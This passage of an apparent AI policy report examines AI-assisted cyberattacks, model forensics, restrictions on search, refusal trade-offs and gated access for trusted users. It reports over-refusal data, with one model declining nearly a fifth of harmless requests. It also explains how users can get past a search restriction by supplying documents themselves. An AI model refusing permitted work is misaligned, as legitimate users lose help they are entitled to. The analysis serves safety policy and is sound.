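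On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Investigators may find evidence of resold access on a developer's servers, but use of a downloaded model leaves no trace there. The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The rise is therefore evidence that attacks have become cheaper and more common, not that models have reached a threshold for finding unknown flaws.

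According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers can embed a watermark in a model's weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of another. These methods may help investigators identify the model an attacker used, but they cannot recover what the attacker asked it. To learn that, investigators need the attacker's computer or the victim's records.

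### Restricting search and tools

If monitoring reveals a danger, the developer can remove search or other tools for some users without withdrawing the model. The retrieval gain gives a first estimate of how much removing search would lower the model's score. Suppose a model scores 60% on a dangerous task with search and 45% without it, and the threshold is 50%. Removing search would bring the score below the threshold, but not by enough to cover the safety margin.

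Contrary to the estimate's assumption, users can supply the documents themselves. Anyone can search separately and paste in the pages, and business customers can connect their own search tool. Removing the built-in search would mostly affect novices who don't know what to look for. To limit experts, a developer would have to restrict what the model does with the documents, for example by blocking whole topics.

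Either restriction also affects legitimate users. A vaccine researcher needs many of the same papers as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and a company's security staff may use the same attack frameworks as criminals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates the trade-off for refusals. In Reflection's conversational safety tests, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. On a separate biology test, it answered 97.2% of the benign questions but refused only 64.6% of the high-risk ones.

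Developers can reduce this problem by giving verified users more access. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and its classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. These programmes need evidence about the account and the institution, which students and independent researchers may find harder to provide.

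Z.ai began with a similar arrangement for GLM-5.3. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model, so the restriction apparently lasted about two months.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, because open models have nearly caught up. The chikungunya platform's fallback to a competitor's model supports this view. But a six-month delay still gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, and the bird-flu researcher had to use much weaker models. To judge whether a restriction is justified, a developer can compare its model with the best one that anyone can download, using the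 same tools for both. If the developer's model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks and the downloadable one scores 55%, the restriction lowers attackers' scores by at most 5 percentage points, while legitimate users who depend on the developer's product may lose far more.
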